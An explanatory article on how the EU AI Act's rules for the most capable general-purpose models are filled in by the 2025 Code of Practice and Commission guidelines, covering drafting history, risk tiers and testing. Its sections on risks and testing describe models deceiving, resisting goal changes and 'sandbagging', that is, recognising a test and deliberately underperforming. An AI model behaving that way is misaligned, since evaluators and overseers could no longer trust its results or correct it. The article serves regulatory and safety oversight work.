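# The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and Commission guidelines: how the EU AI Act sets safety rules for frontier models

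## What the AI Act requires of the most capable models and what it leaves open

The AI Act, or Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of the rules cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool for screening job applicants, and are stricter for products that could do more harm. Chapter V covers the models inside those products. The chapter's strictest rules apply to companies that provide the most capable models.

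Those rules are brief. The Act does not specify which tests a company should run on a new model or how much danger is too much. Most of the detail is in two texts from July 2025. The first is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary text written by 13 independent experts with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The second is a set of guidelines in which the Commission, the EU's executive arm, explains which models and companies it considers the duties to cover. The Act's duties are legally binding, but the guidelines are not, and a company can decline to sign the Code without breaking the law.

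### Which models the duties cover

Article 3 of the Act essentially defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can build into many different products. The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the definition in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In a chatbot, which is an AI system, the general-purpose model is the language model that produces the answers. The model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not the company is based in Europe or charges for the model.

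Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that want to build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models belong to the Act's top tier.

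That top tier consists of models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve. To make it workable, the law presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) named GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models in this tier.

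### Four duties in about 140 words

Article 55(1) gives the providers of these models four further duties: to evaluate the model, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. The provision is about 140 words long and leaves much of the detail for others to settle. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns it into instructions in a 40-page Safety and Security chapter (the Safety chapter).

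The article requires a provider to test its model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things. The article does not name a protocol, and no European standard for such tests existed when the duty took effect. It also does not specify how many tests are enough, whether the company's own staff may run them, or what counts as a bad result. CSET lists the methods that the Safety chapter adds to fill these gaps: benchmarks, red teaming (another name for adversarial testing) and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it.

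The duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is the widest of the four and leaves the most open. Article 55 does not list the risks. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples, including major accidents, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control, but its list is open-ended and a recital creates no duty by itself. Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or basic rights, to public security, or to society at large. The European Commission describes systemic risk more simply as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. An epidemic engineered with a model's help would clearly qualify, but the wording also allows a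 slow decline in the public's trust in news to count, so two companies could read the definition in good faith and list very different risks. The Code's Safety chapter narrows the choice by requiring every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must then look for other risks by a set procedure.

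The Act also does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but gives no scale for judging the result. Article 55 sets no level of risk above which a provider must hold a model back. A company that halved a grave danger would have mitigated it, in the ordinary sense of the word, but might still be releasing something very dangerous. Samwald and colleagues addressed this by adding the concept of acceptable risk, which Article 55 lacks. The chapter requires each company to decide in advance what risk it will accept, but, as CSET points out, the company still makes that decision itself.

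The Act is also unclear about when the duty begins. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", yet under Article 2(8) the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. One can reconcile the two by reading Article 55 to require providers, once they release a model, to account for the risks its development created. Samwald and colleagues took the broader view that providers should assess risks throughout the model's life, including before release. In practice, that settles the question for signatories to the Code, but it remains unclear what the Act requires of other providers.

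On incidents, providers must keep track of "serious incidents", document them and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Here the Act does supply a definition. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
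- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition still fits awkwardly, because it refers to the malfunctioning of an AI *system*, while the duty falls on the provider of a *model*. A model's provider often does not run the product in which the failure happens, and may learn of it late. The definition also seems to exclude near misses, since it requires that harm has followed. The only deadline is "without undue delay", which a company could take to mean two days or two months.

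The security duty, the shortest, requires a provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A thief would most want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the provider's safeguards. Protection that is adequate against a lone criminal would be hopeless against a state intelligence service, and the costs of defending against the two differ enormously. Article 55 doesn't specify which attackers a provider must defend against, so each company can choose, at least until another text specifies them.

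In the Safety chapter's first commitment, each signatory promises to write a Framework, a document that describes how it assesses systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the document, and must reassess it at least every 12 months. Article 55 does not mention such a document. CSET, which called the Act "relatively vague" on implementation, judged that the chapter goes far beyond what the industry was doing in mid-2025. This is good for safety if companies follow the chapter. It also means that independent experts made important choices that the legislators had not made.

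### Who fills the gaps, and with what

The legislators expected someone to make those choices. They set up or relied on three bodies and provided several instruments, which differ in who writes them and how binding they are.

The AI Office has the leading role. Under Article 3, every reference to the Office is legally a reference to the Commission. The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state and advises the Commission. The AI Office prepares the agenda for the Board's meetings and attends them without a vote. The Commission selects the experts on the Scientific Panel, who must be independent of every AI provider. They advise the AI Office on which models belong in the top tier, help it develop evaluation methods, and can formally alert it if they think a model poses a systemic risk.

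A code of practice is a voluntary text that companies can sign and then use to show that they comply with the Act. Guidelines are the Commission's published reading of the law. They clarify, for example, what counts as placing a model on the market and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself (European Commission, *General FAQ*). A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator takes it to comply with the duties the standard covers unless the regulator can show otherwise. An implementing act is a binding measure in which the Commission sets uniform, detailed rules for applying an existing law. Representatives of the member states scrutinise the draft.

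Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The Act grants a presumption of conformity only for following such standards, not for signing the Code, as CSET wrongly wrote in July 2025. Recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant this presumption.

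Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the drafting of codes of practice. The Office may invite all providers of general-purpose models and national authorities to take part, while civil society groups, academics and independent experts "may support the process". A code should cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks and set out proportionate measures for assessing and managing them. It should also state its objectives clearly, with performance indicators where appropriate, and signatories should report regularly on what they have done.

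Article 56 leaves most of the gaps in Article 55 to the drafters of the code. It requires them to identify and manage risks, but not to decide how much risk is too much. The proportionality requirement comes closest, but a measure can be proportionate to a risk and still leave much of it in place. The Act therefore does not settle how much risk is acceptable, which is probably the most important question for a dangerous model, and it does not clearly make anyone responsible for settling it.

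The AI Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself, by implementing act, if no code was finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. The experts missed their deadline of 2 May 2025 and delivered the Code on 10 July, about three weeks before that power would have become available. The Commission and the Board have since confirmed that the Code is adequate, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so neither condition has been met.

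Article 56 originally also let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The European Parliament and Council deleted that provision in July 2026, reasoning that a text with so little legal effect did not need formal approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes its conclusion.

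### The bargain of late 2023

The Commission's original 2021 proposal dealt with particular uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, both the member states and the European Parliament wanted to add them. Their positions differed, but neither included codes of practice for models.

In November 2023, in the last weeks of negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, the term then used for general-purpose models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) carried a report by Reuters, which had seen the paper. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), the three governments wanted no sanctions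 at first. In a passage TechInformed quotes, they argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI, not in "the technology itself". Under their proposal, developers would publish model cards, short documents describing what a model is and does.

The argument has some merit, because the same model can help a chemist or a poisoner, and much depends on the product around it. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model can rarely inspect how the developer trained it, and it cannot remove a dangerous ability from every other product that uses the model. Only the developer can do that, which is a strong reason to put some duties on the developer.

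The three governments lost on the main point, because the final Act makes the duties statutory and lets the Commission fine companies that breach them. But the Act leaves the content of those duties largely to codes, which closely resemble what the governments had proposed. That resemblance and the timing make a link between their paper and Article 56 likely, though it is hard to establish how direct the link was because the final talks were held in private.

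Politics was probably only part of the explanation. Methods for testing models were changing quickly, so a detailed list of tests in a statute would have become outdated. Samwald and colleagues describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". Experts can revise a code far more easily than legislators can amend a regulation. The drawback is that Parliament never voted on the details.

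### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models, including all four in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. In the year between, a provider that ignored Article 55 was breaking the law, but the Commission could not fine it.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The four models on CSET's list all belong to this group. The July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, in some cases until August 2028, but did not change any of the three dates for general-purpose models.

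## How the Code was drafted

Article 56 did not specify who should write the code of practice. The AI Office appointed a small group of outside experts to write it and let companies, campaigners, academics and governments comment on their drafts.

### The authors and the participants

The European AI Office began recruiting participants on 30 July 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited model providers, companies that build on their models, other industry groups, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts to apply by 25 August. Euronews (2024) reported that about 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September. It was held online and was open only to those who had signed up, according to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024).

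The Office set up four working groups and appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to lead them. The first group, under Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert, covered transparency and copyright. The other three produced the Safety chapter:

- Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, chaired the group on technical safeguards, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar.
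- Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament (MEP) now at Stanford University, chaired the group on governance, with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

The chairs and vice-chairs drafted the Code. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), they described the AI Office's part as "organisational support and legal advice". They wrote that the Office had selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests", and to ensure a mix of genders and countries. Their opening statement does not mention pay or how the Office checked for conflicts of interest.

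In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the independent experts who drafted the Safety chapter describe themselves as having experience in "industry, academia, and policymaking". They set out a fuller test of independence for the outside evaluators who examine models under the Code. An evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control.

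Participants could comment in written surveys and at working group meetings. The chairs also had separate workshops with model providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the survey on the first draft 354 and the survey on the second 336. The chairs decided how to use this feedback and warned participants that a change made in response to a comment might not remain in the final text.

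### Three drafts and a final version

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Participants had until 28 November to comment on the first, 15 January on the second and 30 March on the third. These short deadlines probably favoured organisations with full-time policy staff, which large companies are more likely to have than small charities.

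The authors were short of time too, and wrote in December that they had not had enough to produce a more detailed proposal. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), they conceded that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. They delivered the Code ten weeks after the legal deadline. The third draft mentions refinements planned for a "fourth draft", but the chairs never published one, so most of the public first saw the last round of changes in the finished Code.

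In notes in the second and third drafts, the chairs explain what they changed and often who asked for it. These notes are the best public evidence of who influenced the text. The final version has no such notes, so readers can see what changed after March 2025 but usually not why.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every company must assess | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
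| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the company cannot show that the model adds no new risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Required from November 2025, with exemptions | Required, with exemptions |
| Commitments on models with systemic risk | 17 (then called measures) | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Publication of safety documents | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions; model cards suffice | Only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk | Summaries, only where necessary |

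*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of control, which they briefly renamed "loss of human oversight".

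The third draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks. It said the list now covered only risks specific to the most advanced models, and that other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt better with some of the serious risks it had removed. This fits the Act's focus on high-impact capabilities, since a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights, so those who wanted discrimination on the list also had a legal argument.

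The final version kept the four compulsory risks but required companies to do more to identify others. In the third draft, a company had to add another risk only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose one. Under the final text, every company must first list possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination and threats to privacy and democratic processes, and then determine which are systemic.

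**Outside evaluation.** The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing" before release and named the AI Office as a possible tester. Providers objected that there were too few qualified evaluators and that compulsory testing could become a system of prior approval. Others wanted mandatory testing. As a compromise, the second draft made the duty depend on the two conditions in the table and let a company rely on its own assessment if it searched in good faith and found no qualified outside evaluator.

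The third draft was firmer in principle, requiring companies to have outsiders assess every systemic risk they had identified, unless the model was derived from one that had already been through the Code's process or was at least as safe as a comparable model on the market. To ease worries about the shortage of evaluators, the chairs delayed this requirement until 2 November 2025. They also let companies reject evaluators who would not protect trade secrets.

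Samwald and colleagues removed the delay from the final Safety chapter and lengthened the suggested public search for evaluators from two weeks to 20 business days. But under the final text, outsiders would only evaluate the model, while under the third draft they would have assessed the risk more broadly. A company that searches and finds nobody may still go ahead if it accounts for the added uncertainty.

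The number of commitments fell from 16 to 10, mostly because commitments were merged rather than dropped. Outside evaluation moved to an appendix. Assessment during development and reviews of the Framework became part of the first commitment, and the tenth now covers both documentation and public disclosure.

Whistleblower protection became less prominent during drafting. The third draft had a separate commitment that barred companies from retaliating against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks. The chairs wrote it partly because participants worried that the EU's whistleblower law did not apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees. In the final text, non-retaliation is the last item in an "and/or" list under a measure on healthy risk culture.

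In the third draft, the chairs also dropped the performance indicators that Article 56 mentions and said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The indicators proposed in the second draft had included a target that companies define an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks they identify.

Public disclosure is the clearest case of a commitment that became weaker at every stage. The first draft required companies to publish their Frameworks and their reports on individual models, with redactions for security and trade secrets. Providers replied that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The second draft therefore gave them more room to redact and let them publish a model card instead.

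In the third draft, the chairs limited publication of these documents to cases where it is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They acknowledged that publishing them was already common practice in the industry, but said they made the change to fit the Act more closely. Article 55 contains no duty to publish, but its other duties are also very general, and the chairs were willing to add detail to those.

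The final text reduces the documents to summaries and exempts models that are no riskier than an earlier safe one. Under the third draft, the published version of a report was also expected to explain why the company decided to release the model, but the final text does not require this.

### Pressure from each side

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that industry groups mostly found the Code too restrictive, while civil society groups and safety advocates thought its drafters gave in too easily to technology companies. Both complaints can be partly right, since the Code can be demanding for companies and still be weaker than its first draft.

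Technology companies also pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act itself, but it refused. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, called the final Code overly prescriptive and said it exceeded the Act's scope. It conceded that the safety measures were more streamlined, but criticised the Copyright chapter more sharply, saying the provisions on complaints and opt-outs had got worse. The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group, was more reserved and said each company would have to decide whether the Code was workable. The US government sided with the industry, and in April 2025 its mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code.

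Rightsholders, by contrast, objected that the third draft's copyright measures protected them too little. The number of these measures had fallen from 11 in the second draft to six in the third, though some may have been merged, as in the Safety chapter.

Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* gives a favourable account of the drafting process. The organisation, a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found, contributed to all four working groups and found most of its recommendations in the final text. It welcomed the wider range of risks and the outside evaluations, but wanted more guidance on what companies should publish and stronger legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

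MEPs Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim Van Sparrentak accused the Commission of allowing last-minute changes to the Code. They said these changes had removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment and mitigation. Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also said he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft. That fits the change to the list of risks after March.

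The drafts partly support them. The largest cut on transparency was already in the third draft, published in March, but the final version cut further. On risk assessment, the third draft would have given companies four weeks after notifying the AI Office that a new model belonged in the top tier to send it an early assessment, including forecasts and any test results so far. The final text requires only a confirmed Framework by that point. The chairs had also removed a regular check on whether a company has followed its own Framework in the March draft, after providers complained about paperwork, but the final text restored it.

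### Did model providers have privileged access?

In August 2024, before the first draft, an opinion article in Euronews (2024) had already warned that providers would dominate the drafting because the AI Office was inviting them to additional workshops. It argued that the chairs' independence would therefore be crucial.

Providers had an extra channel in the workshops, which the chairs led themselves and listed among the main features of the process. When it announced the third draft, the European Commission (2025) wrote that each draft reflected the views of participants in both the working groups and the provider workshops, about 1,000 stakeholders in all. The workshops were therefore not secret, but the total doesn't show that access was equal, because it includes people who could attend only the working groups.

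The workshops can reasonably be defended, because providers know things about training and testing that nobody else does, and a voluntary code is of little use if no provider will sign it. Article 56 also gives providers a more direct role than civil society groups. The danger is that companies can describe a measure as technically impossible when it is merely inconvenient, with nobody present to contradict them.

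It is harder to tell how much the extra access mattered. In their notes, the chairs attributed several changes directly to providers. For example, the first draft would have required companies to send the AI Office their report on a new model before releasing it. Providers worried that this implied they needed approval, so the second draft made the report due on release. The provisions on publication changed in a similar way.

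Other parts of the text became stricter. The second draft set no fixed deadlines for reporting serious incidents, while the third set limits of between two and 15 days. The time companies must keep incident records rose from 12 months to 36 after participants called 12 too short, and the final version raised it to five years. The commitments on outside evaluation also ended up stricter than in the second draft. The providers therefore did not dictate the text, and they seem to have had the most success where they could argue that a commitment went beyond the Act or came close to requiring prior approval.

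These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the workshops from that of written comments, which providers could also submit. They are also of little use for judging the last round, which is the subject of the most serious allegation. In their letter, the MEPs complained that Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes to the final draft, "while most providers reportedly received the full text". If that is correct, the companies facing regulation had a chance to object to the final wording, and elected representatives did not. But the MEPs were passing on a claim, and the published drafts can neither confirm nor refute it.

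When the Code came out, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, urged providers to sign it, saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." She may have meant all the participants, but she was addressing model providers, so critics of the process could have cited her statement to support their case.

### Could unelected experts settle these questions?

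The 13 unelected people who wrote the Code made some technical choices, such as how to measure a model's abilities accurately. They also made political choices that depended on values as well as knowledge, such as whether every company must assess discrimination and how much the public may read about a dangerous model.

Parliament and the member states did choose this route when they passed the Act. Until March 2025, the experts also publicly explained most of their changes, which is more than legislators usually do in closed negotiations. Companies are free not to sign, though this helps them more than the public, since a citizen who thinks the Code is too weak cannot choose a stricter one.

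The main answer to the objection is that accountable bodies, the Commission and the AI Board, reviewed the Code. They could have found it inadequate, but both approved it.

But according to Partnership on AI, approval came only in the last days before the duties took effect, about three weeks after the experts delivered the text. Rejecting the text then would have left companies with legal duties and no code to guide them. The Commission was also not fully detached from the drafting, because its AI Office had picked the experts and advised them on the law.

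The Board's approval counts for more, since its members answer to national governments. Together the two approvals are probably enough to justify a voluntary text. They do less to justify the changes made after March, which the public could not comment on. Parliament has no formal role in the review, so the MEPs who objected in July 2025 could not reopen the text.

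## Deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable

The first five of the Safety chapter's ten commitments describe one process, which a company must complete before it releases a model with systemic risk. The company writes down how it will judge risks, identifies and analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and reduces any that are not. Then it assesses the model again. The rules on testing fit the European Commission's description of the chapter's contents as "concrete state-of-the-art practices", but the chapter mostly requires companies to decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and to justify that decision.

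### The Framework

Commitment 1 requires a company to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. The Code requires the Framework to include several details that a company might prefer to leave vague. The company must state when it will run quick tests during a model's development, for example at certain amounts of training compute, and justify that choice. It must also give its criteria for accepting a risk, outline the safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and disclose whether and how governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

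In its Framework, the company must also forecast when it will have a model that reaches a higher level of danger than any of its existing ones. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the company explains its assumptions. Forecasts are useful because good safeguards take time to build. If a company expects to reach a dangerous level within eight months and has barely started on the safeguards, the AI Office can see the problem before the model exists.

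A company must go through the full process at least once before release, and again if something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable, such as an accident, a near miss or new tools that make the model more capable. In between, it keeps running quick tests and monitoring how people use the model. In its yearly review of the Framework, the company checks whether the Framework suits the models it expects to have over the next 12 months and whether it has followed the Framework. It must record any departures and the reasons for them.

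METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a sample Framework that is based mainly on the chapter and that any company may copy. It contains example wording and blank sections, and METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code. A company could reuse the sample's headings, but it would still have to choose and justify its own limits.

### Identifying the risks

Under Commitment 2, every signatory must analyse four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model:

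- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use such weapons, or by making the weapons more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The chapter lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.
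- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by finding software vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, especially where people cannot reasonably detect its influence.

A company may conclude that its model adds little to one of these dangers, but it can't skip the analysis.

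The company must also look for other risks, starting with a list of candidates from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include major accidents, concentration of power, child sexual abuse material and "non-human welfare". It must also consider past incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel.

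The company then narrows the list to systemic risks, which must meet the definition in Article 3 of the Act. Other features can strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic, such as harm that is hard to reverse or that a handful of people could cause. The chapter also lists possible sources of risk. These include a model's abilities, such as recognising that someone is testing it, its tendencies, such as discriminatory bias, and circumstances, such as the number of users.

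*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the outcome as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. The four compulsory risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns, and they cover rights only in a limited way, under manipulation. The requirement that companies search for other risks partly makes up for this. But each company decides whether a risk such as discrimination is systemic, and it could leave discrimination out using the same argument that removed it from the compulsory list. The main check is that the company must describe its search to the AI Office, which can ask why a risk is missing.

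For each remaining risk, the company must develop scenarios describing how the harm could come about, and it later designs tests around them. If the only scenario involves a lone amateur, the tests may show little about what a well-funded group could do. The chapter requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, but companies have little established practice to follow. Ziosi, who helped draft the Code, wrote with Plueckebaum and colleagues in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that frameworks for anticipating misuse "remain immature" and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

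### Testing the model

Commitment 3 requires a company to estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. The company gathers background information from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases and expert interviews. It tests the model, works out step by step how each scenario could unfold, and keeps monitoring the model after release. It can express the estimate as a label such as "moderate", a position on a grid of probability and impact, or a percentage range for probability and a euro range for damage. Estimates from different companies are hard to compare, because one company may label a risk "moderate" that another would label "critical".

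Appendix 3 requires the tests in a full assessment to have internal validity, meaning the result is accurate for the test itself. A company can support this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. The tests must also have external validity, meaning the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. A written virology exam could easily have internal validity but lack external validity, since people who can answer questions about growing a virus may still fail to grow one in a laboratory. The tests must also be reproducible, so that other people can get the same result with the same data and methods.

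A model may also score poorly because the tester wrote bad instructions, allowed it too little computing time or gave it no tools. The appendix therefore requires "elicitation", technical work to draw out everything the model can do. Testers may adjust the prompts, let the model run for longer, connect it to other software or train it further. At a minimum, they must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and test the model in the way the company expects customers to use it. Otherwise a company could approve a model that a moderately skilled attacker could soon make far more dangerous.

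Testers must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, making it appear safer than it is. The chapter treats this as a form of deception and requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise it, but does not specify which techniques are good enough. It also requires companies to give their testers, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity and written reasoning, which may contain signs of sandbagging. Testers should also get a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal caused by safeguards doesn't show whether the model could do the task.

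The chapter sets some standards for testers. A relevant doctorate, three years of relevant work experience, or having designed a published and widely used test would each indicate that a tester is qualified. Testers also need enough time, and the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a company that allowed only five days would need to explain why.

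### Outside evaluators

A company's own staff may run these tests, but independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The company may also proceed without outside tests if its search for evaluators fails, provided that it began looking early, promptly contacted those it found, and explains itself to the AI Office. It must then allow for the added uncertainty, which should make the model harder to approve, although the company decides how much weight to give it.

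Outside evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets they need to see. The company must give them adequate access, information and time, by the same standards that apply to its own teams. It may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's responses without their permission. This rule is useful because a company that knew an evaluator's questions could train its next model to handle them.

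After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to any reasoning these versions write out. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria. It may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, either by suing them or by technical means such as closing their accounts.

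That protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The protection seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has admitted, and not a researcher who finds a serious flaw through an ordinary account.

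### Models that are no riskier than an earlier one

Spending a month on outside tests of every small update would be wasteful, so the chapter lets companies compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been through the full process, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must know the reference model well, which in practice usually means it built the model itself. The company must also have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

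The new model then has to meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the company must not know of any other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous. The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for cyber offence but not for biological weapons.

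A model that qualifies still needs a risk assessment. The company can skip outside evaluation, before and after release, and some of its duties to publish and update documents. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

The weakest part of this scheme is that older models can serve as references without ever having passed the process. This probably does little harm at the frontier, since new leading models easily outscore those of mid-2025. A subtler problem is that if each new model could serve as the reference for the next, many trivial increases in risk could add up to a much more dangerous model. The rule that a newer reference model must have completed the full process may prevent this, but the chapter is unclear about whether a model that used the exemption has done so.

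### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision to proceed

Under Commitment 4, the company must define tiers for each of the four compulsory risks, so that it has something to compare its estimates with. A tier is a level of danger, defined mainly by what a model can do, though the company may add other measures such as the model's tendencies. For any other risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

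The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argued that defining an unacceptable level "forces people to decide how much risk they will accept". It also noted that tiers give companies definite points for adding stronger precautions. Without tiers, a company might first discuss its safeguards after a dangerous model was finished and the launch date was set.

The tiers must be measurable, which is hard to achieve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's comment on its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons: "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". The threshold refers to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and reasonable people can disagree about what is significant.

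At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches its highest tier has to define a new one. But the company doesn't have to treat any tier as a stopping point. Reaching a tier can mean only that the model needs more safeguards, and a company could in theory keep adding tiers as its models improved. Whether this is a problem depends on whether the safeguards keep up with the models' risks.

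The company must leave a safety margin when it applies its risk tiers. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model will improve after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, or that people will get around the safeguards. The company should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. The chapter does not set a size for the margin, but the company must give the AI Office details of the margin it uses.

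Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the model's risks are acceptable. "Use" includes the company's own use, so a company that finds a model too dangerous to sell can't simply keep running it for its own research. If the risks are unacceptable, or can be expected to become so soon, the company must correct this before it continues. That can mean holding the model back, restricting access to it or recalling it if it is already on the market.

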